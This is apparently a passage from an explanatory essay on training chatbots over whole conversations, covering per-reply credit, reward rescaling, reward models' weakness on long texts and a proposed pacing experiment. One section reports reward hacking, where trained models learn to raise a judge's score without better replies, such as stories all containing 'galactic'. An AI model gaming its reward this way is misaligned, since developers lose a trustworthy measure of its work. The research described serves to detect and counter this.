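| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average advantage is still 0.5, so the whole conversation counts as much as before. But training now discourages the second reply, even though it is part of a good conversation.

Subtracting the average matters for pace. The reply scores add up to the total change in state, so their average is that change divided by the number of replies. Without the subtraction, training would reward hurrying, because each reply would get a larger bonus when the same improvement took fewer replies.

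The benchmark's scores run from −100 to 100. Training raised Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4. When trained without the reply scores, it reached only −4.9, and when trained without subtracting the average, it reached +10.0. With a different model playing the user, the trained model scored +16.6, so some of the improvement was specific to the simulator it had trained with. The conversations had at most eight exchanges.

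For the ghost story, the state would be the gap between the current level of dread and the requested level, and a reply would earn credit by narrowing that gap. The benchmark's own formula would be wrong here because it treats any rise in negative emotion as a failure. Scoring replies by changes in state can also blame the wrong reply. If the ghost calls to the heir at exchange 5, she follows, and the dread jumps at exchange 6, most of the blame would fall on the reply at exchange 6, even though the previous reply made the jump hard to avoid.

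Developers who combine scores for individual replies with scores for whole conversations also have to keep one from outweighing the other. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent with a reward at each turn for things like tone and avoiding repetition, and another at the end for making the sale within the rules. If the final reward varies ten times as much as the others and the software adds them before rescaling, a typical difference in tone counts for only about a tenth of what it should. The researchers therefore rescaled the two kinds of reward separately before adding them.

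With simulated customers, the full method made a sale in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 24.1% when the rewards were rescaled together and 21.6% when the agent trained only on single turns. Training on whole conversations therefore made more difference than how the rewards were rescaled. The agent averaged 11.4 turns per conversation before this training and 9.9 after it, while another common method raised the average to 12.5. The rewards concerned sales, rules and the wording of messages, so conversation length changed under both methods without being a stated aim of either.

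### Learning to please the judge

A model trained against a score may learn to raise the score without writing better replies, which researchers call reward hacking. In their October 2026 counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues showed that training over several turns doesn't prevent this by itself.

That experiment averaged scores for up to four replies, so it doesn't show what a single score for the conversation would have done. DynSess provides some evidence on that, because its judge read whole sessions. The judge still rewarded something that people didn't value. It rated the model after GSRPO 0.30 points higher overall than the model trained only on the searched conversations, while people rated it 0.03 points higher. On human-likeness, the judge's score rose from 4.13 to 4.50 and people's fell from 3.31 to 3.25.

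Storytelling has the same problem. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories that a reward model preferred, nearly all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model rewarded for the right amount of dread could similarly learn a few words that change the judge's score, so that its scores follow the intended slope perfectly even though the story doesn't frighten readers.

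They look for and penalise such habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of 32 replies with their scores and describes any undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then checks new replies for each pattern, and each match lowers the reply's score by half a point. In single-reply training for counselling, the benchmark score after 200 steps was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them. The penalties also kept scores high in the multi-turn version.

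It is less clear that this would catch a habit of rushing, because in the multi-turn version the judge checks the replies one by one, and every reply in the rushed ghost story is acceptable on its own. The list would need penalties that apply to whole conversations, such as one for reaching the highest level of dread in the first quarter of the story.

### Can reward models read that much text?

A reward model can usefully score a whole conversation only if it can process text of that length. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested this by giving reward models a text, a question about it and two answers, one better than the other. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At around 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four models in the detailed test had fallen below 50%, and it didn't recover at greater lengths. Models with 70 billion parameters did little better than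 one with 8 billion. Some failures were replies in the wrong format rather than choices of the worse answer.

At 400 tokens per exchange, the ghost story passes 4,000 tokens at exchange 10. The comparison is inexact because the long texts were mostly documents and the models are now old. But a reward model with this weakness would stop scoring the story reliably at about the point where the even and rushed versions differ most.

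Extra training helped somewhat, raising Qwen3-8B's average over all the tasks from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5 for guessing. To make reliable training examples, Tang and colleagues picked out the passages that decided which answer was better, had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone, and then put the rest of the text back. This method depends on the evidence being in a few places. A story's pace is spread across a long stretch of text, so cutting the passages between two frightening scenes would change the pace that the example is supposed to teach.

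Huang, He and colleagues (2026) studied long outputs instead. Their benchmark, *Long-form RewardBench*, mostly requires a reward model to pick the best of four long responses, and the best of more than 20 models scored 74.9%. In another experiment, they inserted factual errors or harmful phrases at different points in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and paired each response with an otherwise identical one containing a harmless insertion. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, became less accurate as the responses grew longer and was most likely to miss a problem in the middle. A reward model that outputs only a number was less affected by length, but detected problems mainly when they came near the end.

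Either weakness would make pace harder to judge. The even and rushed ghost stories both end at dread 9, with the ghost in sight. They differ most at exchange 10, and the difference then gradually disappears, so a reward model that gives most weight to the ending would probably score them about the same.

Huang and colleagues found that reward models that output a number did about as well on the benchmark when trained on short responses as on long ones, but generative judges, which write out their verdict, needed the longer examples. A developer with few 40-exchange conversations to train on might do better with a model that outputs a number, although the study tested general quality and not pace.

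### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to stories that follow the pace a user requested. The test would need one reward model and sets of stories that differ only in how fast they escalate. For the ghost story, each set could have three versions of the first 20 exchanges, with the same house, scenes and number of events. Dread would start at 1 and rise by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 points per exchange, ending at 2.9, 4.8 or 8.6, all below the top of the scale. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test would check that the individual replies are equally well written.

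The reward model then scores each version four times, once with each of the three rates requested in the user's opening message and once with no rate requested. The figures below are invented.

| Rate in the story | Asked for 0.1 | Asked for 0.2 | Asked for 0.4 | No request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |

This reward model gives the fastest story the highest score in every column, so it would train a chatbot to rush stories regardless of what the user asked for. But the request does affect the scores. When the user asks for a slow story, the slow story scores 0.7 points higher than it does with no request, and the fast story scores 0.3 lower. If the developer subtracts the last column (no request) from the other three, the requested story ranks first each time. If a reward model produced the same scores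 in all four columns, the subtraction would leave only zeros, and the developer would need new training data.

Two checks would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers should test whether the reward model can identify which of two stories escalates faster, because a model that can't is unlikely to favor one pace consistently. They should also score the same stories both as complete conversations and reply by reply with the history included. Rewards for single replies can in principle add up to any score for the whole conversation, and this comparison would show whether an actual reward model's scores do. With 100 sets of stories, it would take only 1,200 whole-conversation scores and 24,000 reply scores.

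The second stage is more expensive. The researchers would train two copies of one chatbot on the same number of simulated conversations, scoring each copy differently. People would then play the heir and ask for different rates, and a judge that had no part in the training would measure the dread. If the two copies respond equally well to the requests, scoring whole conversations adds cost without improving control of pace.
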